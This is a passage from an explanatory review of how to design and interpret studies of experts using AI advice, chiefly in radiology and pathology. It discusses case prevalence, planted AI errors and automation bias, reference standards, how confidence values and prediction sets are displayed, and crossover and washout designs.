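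The study radiologists weren't told how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed how common it was and became more willing to flag cases. Other differences could have contributed, as the original readers were different people who knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms the women had reported.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) came closer to isolating the effect of prevalence, though it did not compare reading with and without AI. Fourteen radiologists agreed to let the researchers slip test cases into their real work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms under fictitious names, 50 of them with cancer, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session. They missed 12% of the cancers there,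 while the full group had missed 30% in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the setting changed along with the prevalence, but they argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients. Other experiments changed only what readers were told. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists and 30 chest X-rays, half of them normal. The radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they believed that 9 of the 30 were abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they believed that 22 were.

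So an enriched study can give a wrong estimate of how many cases experts would miss at work, and also of the AI's effect if the AI mainly changes how readily they flag cases. AUROC may be safer because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence didn't affect readers' AUROC. To measure sensitivity and specificity in practice, researchers need either close to natural prevalence or a comparison with the original decisions.

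### Difficulty, leaked answers and missing context

A set of obvious cases leaves no room for improvement, so researchers often add hard ones. Evans and colleagues varied the difficulty, and some of the cancers they included came from mammograms that radiologists had originally read as negative. Adding hard cases is reasonable when everyone reads the same cases under both conditions. It is unfair when researchers compare clinicians with an AI working alone, because choosing cases that clinicians got wrong lowers their score in advance, just as choosing cases that the AI got wrong lowers the AI's. Researchers can avoid both biases by drawing cases at random within each class, or can at least report who judged the difficulty and how.

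Researchers must also keep the test cases out of the classifier's training data. A classifier that has learned from a patient's scan and diagnosis may partly reproduce the answer, which would give the experts better advice than they would get on a new patient. For the same reason, every image of a test patient has to be left out of the training set, not only the one the experts see. A split by date is stronger because it also imitates real use, where the model is trained before the cases arise. Jesus and colleagues took their purchases from a period when the retailer's model was already in operation. Hemmer and colleagues split 15,474 houses at random, trained the AI on 80% and drew their 15 experimental houses from the rest. They also checked that the AI's average error on the 15 was similar to its error on the whole test set, because so few cases can easily be unrepresentative.

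Hemmer and colleagues were mainly interested in **contextual information**, which the human has and the AI doesn't. Their AI estimated house prices from the address, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The participants, all laypeople, saw the same facts, and a randomly chosen group also saw a photograph of each house.

| Average error in price | Without photo | With photo |
|---|---|---|
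| Human alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Human with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the group with photographs beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. If the researchers had withheld the photographs from everyone, they would have found no clear synergy. Many medical studies withhold such information. The readers in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study had no earlier mammograms or patient history, and the aneurysm readers learned a patient's age only if they asked. Removing context allows a cleaner comparison of image reading, but it also removes one of the main reasons to keep a human in the decision.

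Prepared images can also make the AI look more dependable than it is, if collecting the data is part of the expert's job. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan, and the operators' decisions about biopsies did not improve (69.8% correct before seeing the AI's output and 69.2% after). A study with prepared images could not have detected this variation, although five patients are too few for a reliable average.

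### Choosing the AI's errors

A study of over-reliance needs cases that the AI gets wrong. If an AI is right 95% of the time, 40 randomly chosen cases will contain about two errors, which is too few to learn much from. Researchers therefore collect real errors, alter real outputs, or make up outputs and present them as an AI's. Experiments that plant errors seem to be rare with professionals outside medicine, and much of the evidence comes from breast imaging.

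For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists saw suggested categories from a "purported AI", so the researchers could control which ones were correct. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists were less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, choosing the right category about 46% of the time, compared with 82% when it was correct. This group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

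Kim and colleagues used real errors made by commercial software. In ten of their 20 brain scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. Each reader read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The table compares their results for the falsely marked arteries with those of the mammography study.

| Experience | Mammograms: right when AI is right | Mammograms: right when AI is wrong | Aneurysms: "certainly not present", without AI | Aneurysms: "certainly not present", with false AI mark |
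|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Middle | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Most | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

With the AI, the trainees in the aneurysm study also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of 30 false findings, compared with 9 without it. The most experienced readers recommended slightly fewer with the AI, 6 instead of 8. Experience seems to protect readers in both studies, but the groups were small. The most experienced group had five readers in the mammography study and three in the aneurysm study.

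The two studies differ on whether the most experienced readers are vulnerable, perhaps partly because only Kim and colleagues compared performance with and without the AI. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they did not, Diagnostic Imaging reported. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify whatever the AI suggested. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% of them right unaided, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, and the other 20 points of the gap reflect the difficulty of the cases.

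The number of errors planted in the advice also affects the readers' overall score. The least experienced mammogram readers were right about 80% of the time with good advice and 20% with bad. With bad advice on 30% of cases, that averages to 62%. If the researchers had planted errors in only 5% of cases and the readers had behaved the same way, the average would have been 77%. But the readers might well have behaved differently, since people may become less vigilant when errors are rare.

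Practice cases affect trust too. Kim and colleagues showed readers five correct AI findings beforehand, partly to build trust, and Dratsch and colleagues started with ten correct suggestions. After seeing ten correct suggestions out of ten, a radiologist can reasonably expect the eleventh to be correct. These studies show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but they don't show that the radiologists trusted the AI more than they had reason to.

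The size of each error also matters. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by a single category to make the errors plausible. When the six radiologists saw the AI first, they followed the altered advice in 36% of cases (42% for the least experienced pair and 30% for the most experienced). The researchers warn that the experiment does not estimate how often such errors happen in real screening.

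The results also depend on which kinds of AI error the cases include. Taib and colleagues built a set of 60 mammograms that included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked. On the missed cancers, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. On the wrongly marked healthy cases, specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. One possible explanation is that some of the AI's marks had scores low enough to reassure readers. The software displayed marks for anything scoring 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, on which six of ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI and two with it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used software from the same company but counted only scores of 40 or more as positive, so by their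 rule the AI was right about this case.

Taib and colleagues' set also had a very different mix of cases from screening, with 14 cancers that the AI had missed and only 6 healthy cases that it had correctly left unmarked. If 3 in 1,000 women had cancer, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' figures for the AI alone imply that, for every 1,000 women screened, it would correctly clear about 957 and miss one cancer. In real screening, a reader who relaxes when the software flags nothing would therefore almost always be right. Taib and colleagues' experiment shows what happens in the rare cases when the software misses a cancer, but other data are needed to estimate how often that happens.

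Kim and colleagues' test set had the opposite gap. They chose its ten true-aneurysm cases because the software had marked them correctly. This partly built in the readers' gain in sensitivity, and the experiment couldn't show whether readers do worse when the software misses an aneurysm. A test set should contain every kind of error whose effect is being estimated. The researchers can then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in practice.

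### Deciding what was correct

All these scores depend on a reference standard, and the simplest option is a panel of experts. Two senior specialists independently reviewed the aneurysm scans and agreed on all 20, but only one patient had had an angiogram, a more definitive test in which doctors inject dye into the arteries. The agreement shows that the specialists were consistent, but they could both have made the same mistake. BI-RADS categories are even harder to verify because a category classifies how the findings look, and no later test can show which category is "true".

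Later tests such as biopsies are usually more accurate, but doctors order them mainly for patients who already look ill. For other patients, researchers can use later outcomes. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues linked their mammograms to a cancer registry and counted every diagnosis within two years. Some of those cancers may have been invisible or absent at screening, so even a perfect reader might have scored below 100%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues note that this is why a two-year window gives lower sensitivity than a one-year window. Evans and colleagues avoided the problem by including only cancers that were visible on the mammogram, at least in hindsight, but one radiologist had to judge which cancers qualified. Outcomes can also depend on the original decision. For example, nobody learns whether a blocked purchase was honest, which is known as the selective labels problem.

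Errors in the reference standard mostly make differences look smaller, provided they are unrelated to the errors of the people and the AI. Suppose a yes-or-no standard is wrong in 10% of cases. A reader who is truly right 95% of the time will match it in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases, and one who is truly right 85% of the time will match it in 78%. The measured gap is therefore eight points, while the real gap is ten.

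Errors in the reference standard distort measured sensitivity more when a condition is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the standard correctly labels all 10 but also labels 1% of the healthy patients as diseased. About 20 patients will then be labeled as diseased, so a perfect reader, who flags only the 10 real cases, will have a measured sensitivity of about 50%.

Errors that the AI shares with the panel are worse, because they can reverse the ranking of the AI and the doctor. Suppose a panel is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and an AI trained on similar panels' labels makes the same 100 mistakes plus 50 of its own. The AI is right on 85% of cases but scores 95% against the panel's labels. A doctor who gets those 100 cases right but makes 100 mistakes elsewhere is right on 90% of cases but scores 80%. If the doctor starts following the AI on the cases the panel got wrong,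 the doctor's score will rise even though the decisions get worse.

Researchers can check for this by rescoring the cases that a biopsy or a later outcome has settled, to see whether the ranking holds. Those cases are not typical, because they include the patients whom somebody thought worth testing, but a result that appears only when the panel's answers are used for scoring deserves suspicion.

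## Deciding what the AI shows: predictions and confidence values

Once researchers have the experts, cases and correct answers, they must choose what the AI shows participants. The same classifier's output can be shown as a label alone, a percentage, a shortlist or a coloured bar. These formats give different amounts of information, so even an ideal user would make better decisions with some than with others.

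### What an ideal user could do with each form

In the earlier example, the classifier gives each of 1,000 patients a value of 5%, 30% or 80%, and the penalty is 4 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Suppose the screen shows only a label, "disease" for the 100 patients at 80% and "no disease" for the other 900. About 11% of those 900 (95 patients) are ill, which is below the 20% threshold for follow-up. A radiologist who knows these frequencies therefore does best to follow the label, for a loss of 400. Her loss was 300 with the values and 700 without the AI, so the label alone gives her three quarters of the benefit of seeing the values.

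The developer could move the label's cut-off to 20%, which would give this radiologist everything she needs. But a colleague who considers the two errors equally bad should then ignore the label, because only 47% of the patients labelled "disease" would be ill. His loss would be 175, the same as without the AI, compared with 115 if he saw the confidence values. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that calibrated probabilities let people weigh errors differently from the model's developers.

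A label with one probability is enough when there are only two classes, since the other class gets the remainder. With more classes it can hide what matters. Suppose a doctor is assessing photographs of two skin complaints:

| | Eczema | Psoriasis | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Second patient | 60% | 30% | 10% |

If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the doctor should refer anyone whose chance of melanoma is above 1/21, or about 5%, so only the second patient needs a referral. But "eczema, 60%" is the correct display for both patients, so the doctor needs to see the probabilities for all classes.

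A verbal grade such as "high confidence" replaces a range of confidence values with a word. An ideal user would interpret the grade as the share of such predictions that are correct, so the user has to know that share. The user loses nothing by seeing the grade instead of the exact value if the best action is the same for every value in the range.

An added explanation, such as a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction, is useful to an ideal user only if it helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones. For example, a doctor might notice from the heatmap that a prediction of pneumonia depends on something outside the lungs.

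### Sets of likely classes

The screen can replace percentages with a set of classes that probably includes the right one. The usual way to build such a set is **conformal prediction**. The developer picks a coverage, say 90%, and collects cases with known answers that were not used in training. Each case's score is 1 minus the classifier's value for the true class, so a high score means that the true class looked unlikely. With 99 such cases, the 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. If it is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every class with a value of at least 15%. On average, at least 90% of the sets will contain the true class, even if the classifier's percentages are badly calibrated.

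The 90% is an average over patients, so the sets can be right more often for some groups than for others. It also depends on new patients coming from the same population as the 99 cases, so an enriched case mix can invalidate it. The set also doesn't rank its members. For the second skin patient, it would be "eczema or psoriasis" and would omit melanoma, although a 10% chance of melanoma is reason enough for a referral.

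Hullman and her co-authors find that there is no single correct way to use a set unless the user knows how often each class is right when it appears. People might form their own answer and check whether the set contains it, or consider only the classes in the set. A very cautious user might compare the worst that could happen with each action if any class in the set were correct, and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Even this user would overlook the second skin patient's melanoma, because it isn't in the set.

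In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people labelled objects and emotions, tasks that don't require professional training. They were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The conformal sets were shorter on average, and a longer set signalled a harder case, so either difference could explain the result.

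There is much less evidence for clinicians. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews by Lu and colleagues in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether conformal sets make clinicians more accurate. The closest is a trial at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*. Physicians had up to two minutes to read each of 16 written cases and could name up to three diagnoses. According to *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a further analysis of the trial, 11 of the 22 physicians also saw the AI's ten leading diagnoses, which included the correct one in only 8 of the 16 cases.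 The list always had ten entries, so its length could not show how uncertain the AI was. Because the other 11 physicians had no AI, the trial can't show whether a list is better than a single label.

### Telling participants how good the AI is

Researchers can tell participants how accurate and how well calibrated the AI is, provided the figures match the cases they will see. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, one group saw performance figures that the researchers had set in advance at a level they thought good enough for clinical use. But all the AI's advice was correct, so any figure below 100% understated its accuracy on those cases, and participants could not over-rely on it.

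Practice cases show participants how the display works, but participants can't learn much about the AI's accuracy from only a few. An AI that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting five out of five cases right, and an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten. Participants need even more practice to check confidence values, because they have to see enough cases at each confidence level to learn how often the AI is right at that level.

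Researchers can avoid giving any impression of an AI's accuracy by introducing it with an unrelated example. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, showed clinicians how a diagnostic tool would look if its task were to identify objects in ordinary photographs. This avoids the trust that a run of correct practice cases creates, but it also leaves clinicians without the accuracy figures that a test of misuse requires.

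### Why calibration may not be enough

Participants may gain little from confidence values even when they know the values are calibrated. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients. She is right 95% of the time on 50 clear cases and guesses on 50 unclear ones. One calibrated classifier gives 95% confidence on her clear cases and 50% on her unclear ones, and another does the reverse. The two have the same accuracy, calibration and spread of values. With the first, her accuracy stays at 72.5%, because its predictions are no better than chance on the cases where she is guessing. With the second, she can reach 95% by relying on herself for the clear cases and on the AI for the rest. To be useful, an AI therefore has to be informative and confident on the cases where its user's judgement is weak.

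A less obvious problem arises when the two kinds of confidence conflict. In this invented example there are 100 patients in each cell:

| | AI's value 40% | AI's value 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor less suspicious | 55 ill | 75 ill |
| Doctor more suspicious | 25 ill | 45 ill |

The AI is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it gives a 40% chance of illness are ill, as are 120 of the 200 it gives 60%. If follow-up is right whenever illness is more likely than not, the best rule is to follow up the patients who worried the doctor *less*. This rule gets 260 of 400 decisions right, compared with 240 for following the AI alone, but no sensible doctor would use it. The pattern could arise if the AI gives too much weight to a feature that also alarms doctors. Among patients with the same AI value, those with the feature would then have fewer other problems.

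In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) call the AI's confidence and the person's **aligned** if an outcome is never less likely when the AI, the person or both are more confident of it. They measure misalignment by the largest drop in likelihood when confidence is higher, which in the table is 30 percentage points (55% against 25%). They showed in earlier theoretical work that misalignment limits how well even a rational person can decide, if that person trusts an outcome more when confidence in it is higher.

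They tested the idea on 703 laypeople with an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black, and said how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their answer. The AI was calibrated by design, because for each confidence value it showed, one pile had more red cards than the value implied and another had correspondingly fewer. The researchers controlled alignment by biasing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, piles with more red than the AI's value implied tended to show less red, so the cards people saw misled them, as the doctor's suspicion does in the table.

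When the first guess was the worse bet, people in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better bet more often than people in the least aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. But these groups saw different cards, and a developer can't change the evidence that doctors see. Only a fourth group tested a remedy that a developer could apply. It saw the same kind of misleading cards as the least aligned group, but the researchers had used data from 302 of the participants to calibrate the AI's values at each level of human confidence. This improved final guesses by about 2 points, with only weak evidence of any improvement when the first guess had been wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer adjustments to help more. So far, alignment is more useful for explaining why calibrated values can disappoint than for fixing the problem.

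### Changing the numbers and their colours

People may also misread the numbers. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If a displayed 90% feels like 80%, a designer could display 90% whenever the true figure is 80%. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried this with laypeople recruited online. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing a predicted chance of repayment.

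Calibrating the model barely changed how closely people's actions followed its predictions. Calibrating it and then applying the prospect-theory correction made actions follow the predictions more closely, while stated trust stayed about the same. The small effect of calibration alone is not very surprising, because the original model was already fairly well calibrated. Its values were off by an average of 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans, and calibration reduced both figures to under 1. People can also follow predictions more closely without making better decisions. For example, someone who cancels whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30% is acting reasonably, even though their answers don't rise steadily with the forecast. The correction also makes the displayed numbers deliberately wrong, which could mislead professionals who have learned to take percentages literally.

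Confidence can also appear as colour. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 laypeople identify objects in blurry images with help from one of three classifiers. Some participants saw only the AI's top choice in green, and others saw all 16 classes, shaded darker green where the AI was more confident. The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would then be right about 73% or 64% of the time, respectively.

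The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, so its shades may have misled people. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. The shaded display also showed the AI's second and third choices, which the plain one left out, so some of the effect may come from seeing more classes.

Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) avoided that second problem in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*. Their 201 participants, also laypeople, all saw the same ranked labels for pictures of plants and animals, and half also saw each label's probability with a coloured bar. Accuracy was 57% with the probabilities and 52% without. This is good evidence that the numbers and bars themselves helped, although participants would have scored 59% by always choosing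 the AI's first label. However, Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled analysis of many experiments found no clear effect of showing confidence.

### What experts have done with confidence values

The expert studies are smaller, and none makes the comparison that Subramanian and colleagues made. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), Wang, Duell and colleagues showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a predicted cell type and an uncertainty score. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with these wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent over-reliance.

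The experts had some excuse, because three of the six wrong predictions came with low uncertainty. Only three correct predictions had low uncertainty, so half of the low-uncertainty predictions in these cases were wrong, and an expert who used the scores as intended would have accepted some of the errors. Every expert saw the scores, so the study cannot show whether they would have agreed with more wrong predictions without them.

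In the French study *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists read 115 throat biopsy slides twice, with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The screen showed the AI's diagnosis, a confidence percentage, the word "high" or "low", and an optional heatmap. In 19 readings of six slides, both the AI and the pathologist missed an invasive cancer. All six slides had low confidence scores. The researchers think the less experienced pathologists disregarded the scores despite a video tutorial and a written guide, and they suggest a pop-up warning.

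That interpretation is plausible, but the AI probably caused only a minority of the 19 misses, because the pathologists had found the cancer unaided in about five of them. The AI helped overall, since the sensitivity figures imply that missed cancers fell from about 54 of 312 readings to 35.

With AI help, the pathologists' diagnoses also agreed better with the reference standard, but only on slides with high confidence scores. The pathologists may have used the scores, but it could equally be that the AI's advice was better on those slides, which would have helped even if nobody had seen a score. The score was also easy to misread because it was the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities. A slide with probabilities of 55%, 35%, 5% and 5% would score 20%, and so would one with 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%.

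In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) gave 28 breast-care professionals several displays in turn, beginning with no AI, then a label, then probabilities for all three classes. When the AI's confidence was low, the professionals agreed with it less and took longer. When its confidence was high, they were slightly less accurate, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance. But a classifier's confidence depends on the image, so the images with high and low confidence also differed in other ways. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice and fatigue could also account for differences between displays.

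A system can hide a prediction instead of showing it with a low confidence value. In a 2025 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with sudden breathing failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. On the conditions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. When the message "the model defers to you" replaced those predictions, accuracy was 55%.

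Hiding the predictions did not restore the 62%, as it should have if clinicians had simply fallen back on their own judgement. They left more conditions untreated, especially if they had never used AI at work. Perhaps they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so they hid every wrong prediction. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong and would probably do worse.

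### Biased models and explanations

One large experiment with experts does isolate the effect of adding explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of the same breathing condition, with chest X-rays. Each clinician was due to see two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model tended to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps that explained the predictions.

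| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician could have used them to spot the bias. Yet clinicians who saw the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps might have reversed more than half the loss or made it slightly worse. A smaller study with a standard model also found little benefit from heatmaps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are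 clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% with heatmaps added, a further gain that was not significant.

### Separating confidence from the prediction

A study of confidence values could copy the way Jabbour and colleagues tested heatmaps, by keeping the cases, the predictions and the timing of the advice the same and randomising only whether the value appears. Four arms would separate the possible effects:

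| Arm | What the screen adds to the case |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | The AI's label |
| 3 | The label and a confidence value taken at random from another case |
| 4 | The label and its real confidence value |

The difference between arms 1 and 2 is the effect of the prediction. Arm 3 shows whether people behave differently just because a number is on the screen, and the difference between arms 3 and 4 is the effect of the information in that number. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar control for explanations. In ten cases, it gave clinicians shuffled explanations of the AI's insulin doses without telling them the explanations were shuffled.

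This separation is harder when the AI's only output is a probability or a risk score, as it was for the credit card fraud analysts. The number is then both the prediction and the confidence value, so researchers have to compare it with a label made by applying a cut-off to the same number, and the result depends on the cut-off they choose.

To test the effect of calibration, researchers can rescale a classifier's confidence values without changing its labels. Temperature scaling, a standard method, makes all the percentages more or less extreme but doesn't change the leading class, as Nizri and colleagues note. Two groups could then see the same labels, one with calibrated values and the other with overconfident ones. The cases should include right and wrong predictions at both high and low confidence. The blood-cell study had no correct predictions with high uncertainty, so it couldn't have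 detected experts rejecting correct advice because of a high uncertainty score.

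## Assigning conditions and deciding how many experts and cases

After settling what the AI shows, researchers must decide which expert sees which case in which condition. An expert can read an X-ray for the first time only once, either with the AI or without it. Researchers must therefore compare a reading made with the AI to one made without it by another expert, on another case, or by the same expert at another time.

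| Design | What stays the same | What can look like an effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, one with the AI and one without | Cases | A difference in skill between the groups |
| Crossover with different cases | Experts | A difference in difficulty between the cases, or practice |
| Crossover with repeated cases | Experts and cases | Memory of the first reading, or practice |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | Experts and cases | A second look at the case |

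### Separate groups

Experts who work in only one condition can't remember a case from the other condition or carry over habits from it. But one group may happen to be more accurate even without AI. If unaided accuracy varies between experts with a standard deviation (SD) of 8 percentage points, randomly assigning ten experts to each group will often leave a gap of 3 or 4 points between the groups' averages, which is as large as some of the AI effects described above. Researchers can have everyone read some cases unaided first to check for a gap, then adjust for it.

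Separate groups also require more experts. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, planned a hypothetical comparison of two kinds of MRI scan for finding a tear in the aorta. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.05 in AUROC (80% power). Eight radiologists would be enough if each read 134 cases with both kinds of scan. With separate groups, the study would need 20 radiologists and about a quarter more readings.

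### Crossovers with different cases

In a crossover design, each expert works both with and without the AI, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If experts see different cases in each condition, they can't rely on memory of a case they have already assessed, but the AI may happen to get the easier ones. The 2026 study *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* avoided this imbalance by rotating cases across conditions. Its 15 readers each assessed three cases unaided, three with a general AI model and three with a specialised one. Each of the 45 cases went to three readers, one in each condition. With only three cases per condition, one hard case could greatly change an individual reader's result, so the design is better for estimating averages than for comparing readers. Researchers can use a similar approach in live practice by randomly assigning cases to conditions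 as they arrive.

Rotating the cases doesn't remove the effect of practice if everyone works in the same order, as the credit card fraud analysts did.

### Crossovers with repeated cases

If experts read the same cases in both conditions, differences in difficulty cancel out too. Researchers usually leave a washout, a pause meant to let experts forget the first reading, and vary the order of the conditions. Suppose the AI adds 4 points to accuracy, and practice adds 3 points to whichever session comes second:

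| Order | First session | Second session | Apparent effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then AI | 70% | 77% | +7 |
| AI, then unaided | 74% | 73% | +1 |

The average of +7 and +1 is the true effect, 4 points. If everyone had worked unaided first, the researchers would have reported 7.

Averaging gives the wrong answer if using the AI changes how people later work without it. Suppose the experts who began with the AI remember some of its findings and score 76% unaided instead of 73%. The AI then appears to lower their score by 2 points, and the average effect falls to 2.5 points. The first sessions still show the correct effect of 4 points, 74% with the AI against 70% without, because up to then the study compares separate groups. Researchers should therefore report results by order and session, although with few experts a discrepancy may only reflect a difference in skill between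 the groups.

People can also drop out between sessions. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a crossover with a 28-day washout. Of its 68 participants, 17 missed the second session, including ten from the group that began with the AI. If the people who leave are those who found the AI least useful, the results will overstate how useful it is.

The right washout length depends on how well experts remember cases. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists viewed ten chest X-rays. At least a day later (typically about 35 hours), they saw new X-rays of six of those patients and six strangers. They said they remembered 50% of the returning patients, but also 20% of the strangers. The researchers designed the test to favour memory, and recognising a patient isn't the same as remembering the diagnosis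 one gave, but a washout of a day or two is still clearly too short.

*Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018), a review of 110 experiments, cites evidence that a gap of 50 days between viewings removed conscious memory of images. But among the 68 experiments in which memory could have affected the results, the median gap was 14 days, and in 14 experiments everyone saw the conditions in the same order.

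Some teams test beforehand whether experts remember the cases. *BAT-RM* (2026), in which 13 cancer doctors outlined treatment areas on scans, used a four-week washout because a pilot had found no significant recall after 14 days. The extra two weeks were sensible, since the pilot had only three participants and 20 cases and could easily have missed some recall.

Experts may also change their minds during a washout for reasons unrelated to the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then with an AI two weeks later. They report a 7% rate of automation bias, which they define as an expert abandoning a correct first estimate to follow wrong advice. But experts rarely reproduce all their answers after two weeks, so some of these reversals might have happened without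 the AI.

### Own answer first

Researchers can avoid the wait by having experts answer, see the AI's output and then revise, as the British GPs did. They can then see directly who changed their mind and whether the change helped. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 points after correct advice and fell by 7 points after wrong advice, and the overall gain was only 1 or 2 points.

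When separate groups of experts decide with and without AI advice, researchers have to infer how many people switched to the AI's answer, using a method that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes. If 60% of unaided experts disagree with the AI about a case, but only 45% of those who see its advice do, then about a quarter of those who would have disagreed seem to have switched.

The main weakness of asking for the expert's answer first is that experts see the AI's output only when they look at the case a second time. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) assigned BI-RADS categories to 223 breasts. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with the AI's output and their own first answers. Because they could see those answers, the four-week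 gap could not make the second reading independent. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), but no group took a second look without the AI, so the study can't show how many categories they would have changed anyway.

The direction of the changes offers a clue:

| AI output | Category raised | Category lowered |
|---|---|---|
| No findings | 12 | 67 |
| Low suspicion | 1 | 5 |
| Medium suspicion | 49 | 16 |
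| High suspicion | 63 | 3 |

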